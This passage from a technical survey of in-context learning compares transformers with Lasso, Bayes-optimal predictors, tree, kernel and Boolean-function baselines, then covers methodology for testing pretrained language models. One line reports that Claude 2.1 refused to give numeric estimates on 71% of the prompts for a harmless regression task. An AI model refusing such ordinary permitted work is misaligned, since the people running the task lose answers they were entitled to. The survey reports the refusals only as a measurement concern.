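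½‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The objective is convex, so simple iterative methods find its minimum without a search over sets.

### How Lasso sets weights to zero

Suppose the examples are (1, 0, 0) → 2, (0, 1, 0) → 0.3 and (0, 0, 1) → −0.6. Each example involves one weight, so Lasso can treat the weights separately. For a weight w with label z, it minimises ½(z − w)² + λ|w|. The solution is the soft-thresholding function

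S(z) = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0),

which moves z towards zero by λ and stops at zero.

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

Ridge regression divides every weight by 1.5 here, so none reaches zero. The slope of its penalty is proportional to the weight, so it shrinks towards zero as the weight does. The slope of the Lasso penalty has size λ however small the weight is, which is enough to set the second weight to zero.

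### Garg's result

The table gives normalised errors on sparse functions. The Lasso and transformer figures are measurements, and the others follow from the arguments above.

| Predictor | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Trying every set of three coordinates | 0 | 0 |

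With 10 examples, the transformer's error is less than a fifth of that of least squares, so it has learned to exploit sparsity. Its error is also close to Lasso's at both lengths, and the small differences are probably noise. If these averages used 1,280 prompts, like the ones for ordinary linear functions, each has a standard error of roughly 0.03 at five examples, where the gap is only 0.04.

The Lasso baseline has a weakness too, because Garg and colleagues tuned its penalty only for prompts of 10 examples. They picked 0.01 from 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. (They divide the squared error by the number of examples, so λ in the formula above is 0.01k.) With another penalty, Lasso might have done better than 0.62 at five examples, perhaps by enough to remove the transformer's small lead.

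On long prompts, the fixed penalty gives Lasso a small, avoidable error. It shrinks each non-zero weight by about 0.01, which leaves a normalised error of around 0.0001. Least squares is exact from 20 examples onwards, so on a logarithmic chart Lasso, the specialised baseline, would look worse than the general one. Choosing a separate penalty for each prompt length, using prompts outside the test set, would avoid both problems.

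On short prompts, Lasso and the transformer are both far from the best possible predictor (bottom row of the table). This gap matters more than the choice of penalty.

### The best predictor for sparse functions

We can write down the Bayes-optimal predictor for any noise level. Let S be a set of three coordinates and X_S the input matrix restricted to those columns. If we knew that S contained the nonzero weights, we would have an ordinary Gaussian task in three dimensions. The best estimate ŵ_S would then come from ridge regression on X_S with λ = σ², the noise variance, and would be zero outside S.

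To find out how plausible S is, we ask how likely it was to produce the labels. Given S, they are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C_S = X_S X_Sᵀ + σ²I. All 1,140 sets are equally likely before we see any examples, so by Bayes' rule

p_S is proportional to det(C_S)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ yᵀC_S⁻¹y),

and the best weights are the average Σ p_S ŵ_S. The calculation has the same form as dMMSE, the ideal retriever, but it averages over sets of coordinates instead of stored tasks. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) derives a similar average for exact labels, with two least-squares solutions weighted by how well a lower-dimensional and a higher-dimensional model explain the prompt.

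A small example shows how this differs from Lasso. Suppose exactly one of three weights is non-zero, the true weights are (2, 0, 0), and the labels have no noise. The first example is (1, 2, −1) → 2 and the second is (1, 1, −2) → 2. With a penalty close to zero, Lasso picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

| Method | Weights after one example | Weights after two |
|---|---|---|
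| Least squares | (0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | (0.36, 0.55, −0.55) |
| Lasso | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.67, −0.67) |
| Bayes-optimal | (0.47, 0.53, −0.47) | (2, 0, 0) |

After one example, any of the three coordinates could explain the label, so the optimal predictor spreads its weight across all three. A model with dense weights on a short prompt may therefore be handling sparsity correctly. After two examples, only the first coordinate fits by itself, and the optimal predictor is exact. Lasso selects the other two coordinates instead, because their absolute weights sum to 1.33, less than the true weight of 2.

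In Bayesian terms, Lasso finds the most probable weights when each weight has a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Garg's weights have a different prior. Also, the estimate that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible weight vectors, weighted by their probability given the data, and this usually differs from the most probable vector.

A model could have the same average error as Lasso and be wrong on different prompts, because equal error implies equal predictions only when the baseline is optimal. Beating Lasso would show only that the model uses information Lasso leaves out, such as the exact number of non-zero weights. The decomposition of the error shows that, with five examples, the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the optimal ones is 0.58.

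### Why a transformer might fall short of it

Training rewards the better predictor. The loss averages over 41 positions, so eliminating just the error after five examples would lower it by 0.014, about a thousand times the gain from perfecting the predictions after 40 examples on ordinary linear functions.

The search may be too hard for the model. By a rough calculation, with five examples the best of the 1,139 wrong sets typically fits the labels with an error of only about 0.05, while the label vector has a norm of about 4. The model would have to compare more than a thousand candidates in 12 layers, accurately enough to tell a nearly perfect fit from a perfect one. The error is only about 0.001 with four examples and much larger with ten, by which point Lasso also does well.

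Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, argue that trained transformers behave like the Bayes-optimal predictor. Their most direct evidence comes from a task with only two hypotheses, in which the first of 10 weights was either 3 or −3 and the other nine were Gaussian. The optimal predictor averages the two possibilities, and the transformer's errors and implied weights matched it almost exactly at every prompt length. The implied first weight started near 0 and moved to 3 or −3 as the prompt grew. When the first coordinate of every input was zero, the examples gave no information about the first weight, and the implied weight stayed near 0.

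They didn't compare the transformer with the optimal average for sparse functions, because computing that average "appears to be intractable". It is intractable in general, but with 3 non-zero weights out of 20 it takes only 1,140 small ridge regressions per prompt. They used Lasso as the baseline instead, and the transformer's error followed it closely. The transformer's implied weights were close to those of least squares on short prompts, where both were near zero, and agreed with Lasso's on longer ones.

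On long prompts, Lasso and the optimal predictor are both close to the true weights, so a model that agrees with one also agrees with the other. Prompts of about 4 to 12 examples would distinguish them, because Lasso still makes mistakes there. Ahuja and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the optimal predictor if Lasso is close to it, and leave checking this to future work. With exact labels, Lasso is not close at five examples, where its error is 0.62 and the optimal error is zero. So the sparse results suggest that the model uses the prior but falls well short of the ideal average, even though the two-hypothesis task shows that transformers can compute such an average when doing so is easy.

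Ahuja and colleagues also quote a bound of 2s log(d/s) + 5s/4 examples, about 15 here, for exactly recovering s non-zero weights out of d. The bound applies to convex methods like Lasso and does not limit what a transformer could do. In another of their tasks, the weights formed a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one, and a 24-layer transformer did better than the usual convex method.

### Running Lasso inside a transformer

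Proximal gradient descent solves the Lasso problem by alternating two operations. It takes a gradient step on the squared error, then applies soft-thresholding:

w ← S(w + η Xᵀ(y − Xw)),

with a threshold of ηλ. In the three-example case above, one step of size 1 from zero weights gives (2, 0.3, −0.6) before thresholding and the Lasso answer (1.5, 0, −0.1) after it.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, fit each round into one transformer layer. Attention computes the gradient step, much as in the construction for plain gradient descent. Soft-thresholding goes to the other half of the layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Its basic unit, ReLU, returns a number if it is positive and zero otherwise, and two such units are enough for each weight:

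S(z) = ReLU(z − threshold) − ReLU(−z − threshold).

The construction needs at most two attention heads per layer and 2d feed-forward units. It uses about βB²/ε layers to bring the Lasso objective within ε of its minimum, where β bounds the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/k and B is at least twice the length of the Lasso solution.

For Garg's task this guarantee is very loose. With 40 examples, β is about 3 and B² is about 12, so 12 layers guarantee an objective within about 3 of the minimum, while setting all the weights to zero gives an objective of about 1.5. The construction may do better in practice than its bound, but the theorem can't explain the accuracy of a 12-layer model.

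Bai and colleagues prove a sharper result for noisy sparse functions. Given enough examples, the transformer's squared error exceeds the noise variance σ² by at most a constant times σ² s log(d)/k, ignoring a term for the probability of failure. The excess error of least squares is roughly σ²d/k, so the transformer's advantage is large when s is much smaller than d. However, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to 1/σ², so this result doesn't cover exact labels either. They also prove that a transformer that minimises the training loss over enough prompts will predict about as well, but not that the trained network runs Lasso.

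More recent theory uses in-context Lasso as a building block. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) approximates general functions by linear combinations of fixed features, with coefficients whose absolute values have a small sum, and builds transformers that find these coefficients by proximal gradient steps. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) extends the approach to dependent observations along a path. It proves that stopping with the Lasso objective γ above its minimum adds an error of order only γ/λ, so an approximate solution is enough. Both results again concern what a transformer can do with suitably chosen weights.

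### Evidence from trained models

A trained 12-layer model that ran one ordinary proximal step per layer should do about as well as 12 steps of the algorithm. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this on Garg's task with 10 examples in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*. Their 12-layer GPT-2-style model beat both 12 proximal steps and 12 steps of a faster variant with momentum. As with plain gradient descent, one standard step per layer is too slow to account for the model's performance.

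They propose that each layer also multiplies the gradient by a matrix learned in training, like the preconditioner in the section on gradient descent. They prove that some choice of these matrices makes the error shrink exponentially with depth. For three non-zero weights, though, the theorem requires at least 800 log(60/δ)/c examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure and c is an unspecified constant, so prompts of 10 examples are too short unless c is very large. When Liu and colleagues trained this algorithm directly with 12 steps, it beat the standard methods but did worse than both of their transformers. It was also trained on fewer problems and with a different loss, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the transformers use something similar.

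In another experiment, they drew the non-zero weights only from the first 10 coordinates, in both training and testing. The transformers improved greatly, but the standard algorithms did not. Neither did the learned algorithms, although they had also trained on the restricted functions. The transformers had clearly learned where the weights could be. Their improvement doesn't require any use of sparsity, because least squares on those 10 coordinates is exact with 10 examples.

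In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) took models trained on noisy functions with 4 non-zero weights out of 16, switched off one attention head at a time, and measured how much the error rose. In the first layer all the heads mattered about equally, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the rest. The researchers then kept every head in the first layer and only the most important one in each later layer. After some further training, this pruned model performed almost as well as the original at every layer.

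Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on it. For each coordinate j, the first layer would compute

r_j = (1/k) Σ xᵢⱼ yᵢ,

the averaging estimate of that weight, and multiply the coordinate by it. Gradient descent then learns quickly along coordinates that correlate with the labels and slowly along the others. In terms of the original inputs, the first step moves each weight in proportion to r_j³. Averages of 2, 0.3 and −0.6 become steps proportional to 8, 0.027 and −0.216, so stopping early has an effect rather like soft-thresholding.

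The averages are unreliable on short prompts. In Garg's task with 10 examples, the average for a coordinate whose true weight is zero typically has magnitude 0.55, not much below that of a nonzero weight. Consistent with this, the proved error is comparable to Lasso's when there are more examples than coordinates and worse when there are fewer.

As evidence for the preparation step, Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent on the query vectors taken after the first layer. Vectors from models with 4 or 8 heads led to lower errors than those from a one-head model. This suggests that the first layer's processing is useful, but many kinds of preparation would give the same result.

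The formula allows a more specific test. If r_j is exactly zero, the method ignores coordinate j, whatever its true weight. Take the examples (1, −1) → −1 and (1, 0) → 1, which come from the weights (1, 2). The first coordinate's average is zero, so the method predicts 0 for the query (1, 0), even though the prompt contains that input with the label 1. Least squares gives 1, and Lasso with a small penalty comes close. Similar prompts in 16 dimensions would show whether a trained model depends on these averages.

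### Comparing a trained model with the exact average

In *LinearPFN*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) make the comparison missing from the earlier studies. Their 31.5-million-parameter transformer takes a table of data and estimates which variables, and which pairs of variables, affect the outcome. They trained it on 2.4 million synthetic datasets in which many of the true effects were zero. With up to five variables there are at most 1,450 possible sets of effects, so they could compute the Bayes-optimal average exactly. On new datasets from the training distribution, the model's estimated weights had a correlation of 0.993 with the optimal weights.

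Even with a correlation that high, the model can be noticeably less accurate than the optimal average. On a benchmark that combined real input data with simulated outcomes, again with up to five variables, the root-mean-square error in the weights was 0.065 for the model and 0.050 for the optimal average. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses a similarly limited measure, cosine similarity, to compare a neural network with Lasso in 100 dimensions. Lasso scores close to 1 at every level of sparsity, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the weight vector, so it doesn't reflect shrinkage, Lasso's characteristic error.

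Schiekiera and colleagues also compared their model with Lasso on all 10,000 benchmark datasets, which had up to 30 variables. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly selected effects, the model averaged 0.77 and Lasso 0.48. Their errors in the weights were much closer, at 0.041 for the model and 0.049 for Lasso. The distribution of the effects was built into the model, which gave it an advantage, but it still selected effects better than Lasso when the researchers changed the effect sizes or the noise.

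Garg's model had a harder task because it learned only from the labels, while Schiekiera and colleagues also trained theirs on the true weights and on which of them were non-zero. Schiekiera's datasets all had at least 20 rows, so their results don't cover the very short prompts on which Garg's transformer and Lasso both do much worse than the optimal predictor.

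## Decision trees, neural networks, Boolean functions and smooth functions

For the linear tasks so far, a formula for the best prediction follows from how the experimenter generates the prompts. Decision trees and neural networks have no such simple formula, so researchers usually compare the transformer with algorithms that practitioners would use. This comparison shows which method does better on these prompts, but not how close either comes to the lowest possible error.

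### Decision trees

Garg and colleagues drew random trees of depth 4 on 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Each of the 15 internal nodes checks whether one randomly chosen coordinate is positive, and each of the 16 leaves holds a Gaussian value, which is the label of every input that reaches it. These are the normalised errors with 100 examples:

| Predictor | Original inputs | Signs of the inputs only |
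|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not needed |

Greedy learning builds a decision tree from the root down, choosing at each node the split that most reduces the variance of the labels. XGBoost, a widely used program, sums the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

On the original inputs, both baselines must choose a coordinate and a threshold for every split. With 100 examples there are 99 × 20 = 1,980 possible first splits, and many look good by chance. The transformer had learned in training that the threshold is always zero. Giving the baselines only the signs of the inputs leaves 20 possible first splits and halves XGBoost's error. Garg and colleagues had already tried 392 combinations of settings for XGBoost, but no setting could specify where the thresholds were. A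 fair comparison should give the baselines any information that is the same in every training task.

Besides the signs, the transformer could have learned to use repeated labels. The labels are exact, so two examples with the same label almost certainly reached the same leaf. Splitting first on the right coordinate never separates such a pair, while splitting on an irrelevant one separates it half the time. Greedy learning doesn't use this information. It chooses splits by the variance they explain, which is a poor guide here because the true first split explains only about 1/16 of the variance on average, and with 100 examples the best of a dozen irrelevant coordinates can explain 4% or 5% by chance.

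The best predictor for these trees is also less out of reach than it seems. All trees that fit the examples exactly, with a different value at each leaf, are equally probable, so the optimal prediction is the average of their answers. There are 20¹⁵ ways to assign coordinates to the nodes, but we don't have to list them. If Z_h(S) is the share of trees of height h that fit a set of examples S, then

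Z_h(S) = (1/20) Σⱼ Z_{h−1}(S where xⱼ > 0) · Z_{h−1}(S where xⱼ ≤ 0),

where the sum leaves out any coordinate that separates two equal labels. For depth 4 this recursion needs at most 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, leaf evaluations per prompt. By a rough calculation, the optimal error with 100 examples is around 0.01, so the transformer is far ahead of XGBoost and still about ten times worse than it could be.

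Garg and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the trained model might yield better algorithms for learning trees. That would be less useful if the model's advantage came from matching identical labels, which rarely works on real data. Retraining and retesting with slightly noisy labels would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Two-layer neural networks

The next function class consists of networks with 100 hidden units,

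f(x) = Σ αᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

with random Gaussian weights. As a baseline, Garg and colleagues trained a network of the same shape on each prompt's examples, using 5,000 steps of Adam. With 100 examples, this network and the transformer both had an error of 0.17.

Splitting the function into simpler parts helps interpret that number. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, half of the average squared output comes from a linear function of the input. The average of the |z| terms is a constant, which accounts for another 32%. Ordinary least squares with a constant term would therefore have an error of roughly 0.24 with 100 examples, although it can't represent the curvature.

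We can also estimate the best possible error. A random network this wide behaves much like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. The best predictor for a Gaussian process is kernel ridge regression, which predicts

Σ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with c = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where the kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, and λ is the noise variance. For these networks,

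K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π,

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. A standard approximation for high dimensions puts the error of this predictor at about 0.16 with 100 examples. The transformer and the trained network are thus both close to optimal, but a purely linear method isn't far behind, so this test says little about how well either handles curvature.

Garg and colleagues then tested the same transformer on linear functions, which it had not seen in training. The last column below is a calculation with the network kernel.

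| Examples | Transformer | Network trained with Adam | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Least squares has zero error in every row. Given 20 examples, the transformer does much worse than least squares, but about as well as the best predictor for the networks it was trained on. It seems to treat a linear function as an unusual network, so its errors here reflect its training tasks more than any weakness at regression.

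### Boolean functions

For Boolean functions, which map a string of bits to 0 or 1, even the ranking of the baselines changes from task to task. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers from scratch on several classes of these functions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the last input of a prompt. The feedforward network is trained separately on each prompt's examples.

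| Task | Bits | Points in prompt | Averaging | Neighbour rule | Feedforward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 28 | 70 | 68.2 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Integer halfspace | 20 | 70 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 20 | 140 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
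| Nearest neighbour | 10 | 100 | 66.6 | 100.0 | not tested | 100.0 |

A conjunction is 1 only if certain bits have required values, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0". On random inputs nearly every label would be 0, so a model that always answered 0 would score over 99%. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore changed the inputs so that at least 30% of the labels were 1, which lowered that model's score to 69.9%.

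A classical algorithm for conjunctions starts with every possible requirement and removes any requirement that an example labelled 1 violates. Each such example eliminates a wrong requirement with probability one half, so almost none remain after 20. As the prompt grows, the transformer's accuracy rises about as fast as this algorithm's, which is stronger evidence than beating the nearest-neighbour baseline.

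Majority returns the more common value among a hidden subset of the bits. Every relevant bit pushes the label in the same direction, so averaging works well and is a harder baseline to beat than the neighbour rule. An integer halfspace is a weighted vote with whole-number weights, and the feedforward network beats the transformer on this task. If Bhattamishra and colleagues had used only a neighbour rule, the transformer would have looked like the better learner on both tasks.

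### Why the neighbour rule wins on parity

The parity of two hidden bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Flipping one bit of a 10-bit input leaves the label unchanged in eight cases out of ten, because eight bits are irrelevant. There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so with 139 examples the nearest one is at most one bit away about 78% of the time. Adding up the cases gives the neighbour rule an expected accuracy of about 79%, close to the measured 81.7%. With three relevant bits out of 20, the nearest example typically differs in four or five bits, and the rule does little better than guessing.

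The transformer's 53.7% is also little better than guessing, although the feedforward network gets every answer right from the same examples. There are only 45 possible pairs of bits, and each example rules out about half of the wrong pairs, so 15 examples nearly always identify the right one. The transformer could even have stored all 45 functions in training. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a transformer retrieved tasks almost perfectly from a list of about 64.

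Capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation. When Bhattamishra and colleagues began each prompt with examples that reveal the relevant bits, the transformer learned sparse parities perfectly. The difficulty seems to lie in training, where the gradients fell almost to zero after a few iterations. The best predictor would minimise the training loss, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it, or even to find a neighbour rule that would do much better than guessing.

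Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which tasks are hard. The best candidate was the average correlation between two functions from the same class, which is 95% for conjunctions, 21% for majority and nearly zero for parity. But it is also nearly zero for integer halfspaces, which the transformer learns fairly well, so low correlation can't be the whole explanation. The parity result comes from one set of 2023 training runs, so it doesn't show that transformers can never learn parity in context. Garg's models also made no progress on 50-dimensional linear functions until they were trained with a curriculum.

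### A task whose answer is a neighbour rule

In the last row of the Boolean table, the first 20 labels in each prompt are random. Each later label matches the label of the nearest earlier input, measured by cosine similarity. The transformer learned this rule perfectly, while four architectures without standard attention scored between 79.1% and 90.6%.

The same type of network therefore learns to copy the nearest label when that is the right answer and something close to least squares when the functions are linear. The architecture makes a neighbour rule easy to represent, but the training tasks determine whether the model uses it. A finding that a transformer does or doesn't act like a neighbour rule therefore applies only to the training tasks used.

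### Choosing among algorithms

One model can also behave like different algorithms on different prompts. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on 20-dimensional linear functions with several levels of label noise, without giving it each prompt's noise level. With weights of variance 1/20, the best ridge penalty is 0.2 when the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and 5 when it has standard deviation 0.5. The table gives approximate errors with 20 examples, measured against noisy labels.

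| Predictor | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.43 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 5 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.01 | 1.25 |

The single transformer came close to both 0.11 and 0.64, which no fixed penalty can do. Models trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other. In another experiment, one model came close to the best baseline on both linear regression and classification, where the labels are the signs of a linear function.

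Bai and colleagues describe two ways a transformer could choose a learning method for a given prompt. It could fit several methods to part of the prompt, test them on the remaining examples and use the one with the smallest error. Or it could inspect the prompt first, for example by checking whether all the labels are 0 or 1, and then run the appropriate method. They prove that there are transformer weights that implement each approach.

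The experiments don't show that the trained model does either. The Bayes-optimal predictor for mixed noise runs every ridge regression and averages the results, giving more weight to the noise levels that better explain the labels. A model that approximated this average would have the same low errors without choosing a method. The theory doesn't settle this, because its bound on the excess error is a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3), for K noise levels and N examples. With two levels and 20 examples, this expression is 0.33 before multiplying by the constant.

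Bhattamishra and colleagues varied the examples instead of the noise. A teaching sequence is a short list of examples that identifies a function uniquely within its class. For the conjunction "bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0" on four bits, one such sequence is

1000 → 1, 1101 → 1, 0000 → 0, 1010 → 0.

The first two examples show that bits 2 and 4 don't matter, and the last two break each requirement in turn.

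A transformer trained on ordinary prompts couldn't take advantage of these sequences and needed many more examples. One trained only on prompts that began with a teaching sequence was accurate immediately after that sequence, but did poorly on ordinary prompts. A third, trained on an equal mixture, was nearly optimal on both kinds of prompt.

Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that the third model learned two algorithms and uses the better one for each prompt. However, the classical crossing-out algorithm would also pass both tests. In the example above, the first two inputs leave only the two correct requirements, so the algorithm needs no special mode for teaching sequences. The model may instead have learned a single, more general method.

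The model trained on ordinary prompts gives clearer evidence. Its accuracy on those prompts was close to the classical algorithm's, but it failed to exploit sequences that the classical algorithm would solve after two examples. The two must therefore work differently, which the accuracy curve on ordinary prompts did not show.

### Smooth functions and local methods

If we know only that a function is smooth, examples far from the query give little information about its value there, so a good method has to rely on nearby ones. Statisticians often use local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial with more weight on nearby examples and evaluates it at the query. With a polynomial of degree zero, this is the kernel smoother that a single attention layer can compute.

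The width h of the neighbourhood involves a trade-off. If the function has smoothness α, meaning roughly that a suitable polynomial fits it within distance h with an error of order h^α, the squared error from the fit is of order h^(2α). A neighbourhood of width h in d dimensions contains about nh^d of the n examples, so noise contributes an error of order 1/(nh^d). The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2α+d)), and the total error is then of order

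n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

No method can achieve a faster rate over the whole class of such functions. In three dimensions, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many examples when α = 1, but only 2.8 times as many when α = 3. The polynomial matters because plain local averaging doesn't benefit from the extra smoothness.

*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* proves that a transformer can reach this rate for any α. In the construction, three blocks measure each example's position relative to the query and compute its weight. Further blocks compute powers of these positions, and the last blocks run gradient descent on the weighted least-squares problem. The numbers of blocks and parameters grow only as log n, whereas earlier constructions needed parameter counts that grew as a power of n.

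The theorem also covers a transformer that comes close enough to the lowest possible loss on sufficiently many training prompts, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training will find such a transformer. In the paper's simulations, the trained transformer's error falls with the number of examples at about the same rate as a local cubic fit's. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the transformer fits local polynomials.

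Matching a local method here is not a sign of weakness in a transformer, because the local method already has the best possible rate. On linear functions it would be a failure, since a distant example is as informative as a nearby one and averaging neighbours wastes most of the prompt. However, some local methods do not average labels. A local polynomial of degree one fits an exact linear function perfectly once the neighbourhood contains enough examples, so it would pass the earlier tests against neighbour rules, which rule out averaging but not the use of nearby examples.

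### Kernel regression in a trained transformer

For smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the best predictor is again kernel ridge regression. Like a kernel smoother, it uses each example's similarity to the query, but it also accounts for how similar the examples are to each other. Suppose the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), two examples at x = 1 both have the label 2, and one example at x = −1 has the label 0. At x = 0, all three are equally similar to the query, so a kernel smoother predicts their average, 1.33. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0.1 predicts 1.03, because the two examples at x = 1 provide little more information than one.

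Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, show how softmax attention can help compute this predictor. The method starts with c = 0 and repeats

c ← c + η D⁻¹(y − (K + λI)c),

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of K. With suitable scores, softmax attention multiplies a vector by D⁻¹K, which is the kernel smoother. The smoother is then one step in a regression calculation, and repeated corrections turn its rough average into the optimal prediction.

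To see whether trained models do something similar, Yan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on Gaussian-process functions in 5 dimensions, with up to 40 examples. They fitted a linear readout at each layer and compared its errors with those of four iterative methods. Only the method above matched the gradual improvement from layer to layer. Conjugate gradient improved too quickly, and two forms of gradient descent improved too slowly. In the middle layers, the number of steps that best matched the model grew almost linearly with depth. The match was weaker when they changed the kernel, and no single method matched a model without softmax.

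These results favour one of the four methods, but they don't establish that the model runs it. The construction uses two blocks per step and five more for setup, so a 12-layer network has room for only three steps. That would leave most of the problem unsolved, so the trained model must be doing something more efficient.

The trained models also kept using the ridge penalty suited to their training noise when the test noise was different, just as Garg's linear model kept predicting as if the labels were exact. At the highest noise level, one model's error was 23% lower than that of exact kernel regression with the training penalty. Yan and colleagues suggest that 12 layers stop the calculation early, which would limit how much noise the model fits.

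A transformer could also predict smooth functions without relying on nearby examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct a network whose attention layers compute the powers 1, x, x², … of each input, and whose last layer fits one polynomial to the whole prompt. This approach makes sense if every training function is close to a low-degree polynomial, because distant examples are then informative too.

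We could test which approach a trained model uses by changing the label of one example far from the query and measuring the change in the model's prediction. A local polynomial fit does not change if the example is outside its neighbourhood, while a single polynomial fitted to the whole prompt usually changes everywhere. With kernel ridge regression, the change also depends on the other examples, so we would need to compute it for the same prompt before comparing it with the model's.

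## Running the comparison on pretrained language models

The regression experiments so far used transformers trained on numerical prompts much like their test prompts, whereas a pretrained language model learned from text. We can still show it examples of a function, ask for the next output and compare its answers with the same baselines, but some of the earlier reasoning doesn't apply.

### Numbers as text and an unknown prior

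A language model splits all text into fragments called tokens, so it reads "-81.93" as a few tokens and writes its answer the same way. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) notes that neither the tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes numerical distance. If the right answer is 29.99, then 30.00 differs in every digit but is off by only 0.01, while 29.19 differs in one digit and is off by 0.80.

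The training loss also affects which answer the model gives. Training on squared error pushes a model towards the average of the possible answers. A language model learns the probability of each next token, and at temperature zero, a common setting in these tests, it always writes the most probable one. Suppose the examples leave a 40% chance that the answer is 10 and a 60% chance that it is 20. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 16, but a language model with perfect probabilities would write 20. Averaging many answers sampled at temperature one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, would give a fairer comparison with ridge regression.

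The task prior is also unknown. We could compute the best predictor for the training data of a model trained on 64 weight vectors, but nobody can do this for text from the web. We can compute the best predictor for the test functions, but a model may do worse than that predictor simply because its prior favours other kinds of function. If the test function is a familiar benchmark formula, the training text may also contain it.

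### Setting up the prompts

*From Words to Numbers*, by Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, uses a prompt that begins with an instruction to give only the best estimate of "Output". Each example then lists its values on lines such as "Feature 0: -2.06" and "Output: -81.93", and the prompt ends with the query's features and an empty output line. The researchers gave every model the same prompt, with 50 examples and one query, and repeated this for 100 random datasets.

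Random linear functions are the safest choice because the model can't have stored the weights. The experimenter should draw new weights for each prompt and keep the number of decimals fixed, since rounding limits how accurate any method can be. Vacareanu and colleagues rounded to two decimals, so each input was off by 0.0025 on average. Their weights averaged 50, so even a predictor that uses the exact weight would have an expected error of about 0.125 on a function of one variable.

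The examples should be in random order. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) found that sorting them by label made predictions worse. Ascending order pushed the predictions up, and descending order pushed them down.

We also need to count the prompts that produce no number. Claude 2.1 gave invalid answers to 71% of the prompts for one linear task, usually because it refused to estimate without context. If a model refuses mainly on hard prompts, leaving out the refused prompts makes it look more accurate than it is.

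Every baseline should get the same rounded examples and suitable settings. Vacareanu and colleagues used the defaults of a standard software library, which set the ridge penalty to 1. With 50 exact examples of a one-variable function, this penalty shrinks the weight by about 2% and gives an error of roughly 0.8, six times the rounding limit. A language model could easily beat this baseline without doing anything better than regression.

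### Code tools and written reasoning

A model that can run code can call a least-squares routine and return the exact answer, so a test of in-context learning has to be run with code tools switched off. *The Illusion of Replacement* distinguishes calling a routine from computation inside the language model, where the network produces the prediction by processing the tokens itself.

Written reasoning is harder to classify, because the model does the work itself but has far more computation available. A 12-layer transformer that answers immediately has only 12 layers to improve its estimate. If it writes out intermediate results, it can read them back and continue. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami, 2026) models reasoning about linear regression as repeated refinement of the weight estimate. Depending on the amount of training data and the length of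 the prompt, more steps can reduce the error exponentially, reduce it slowly, stop helping or increase the error. A paper should therefore report results with written reasoning separately from results for immediate answers.

Reasoning can also hurt performance. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) attributes part of the harm to the distance the reasoning text puts between the examples and the answer. Moving the same text in front of the examples improved performance substantially.

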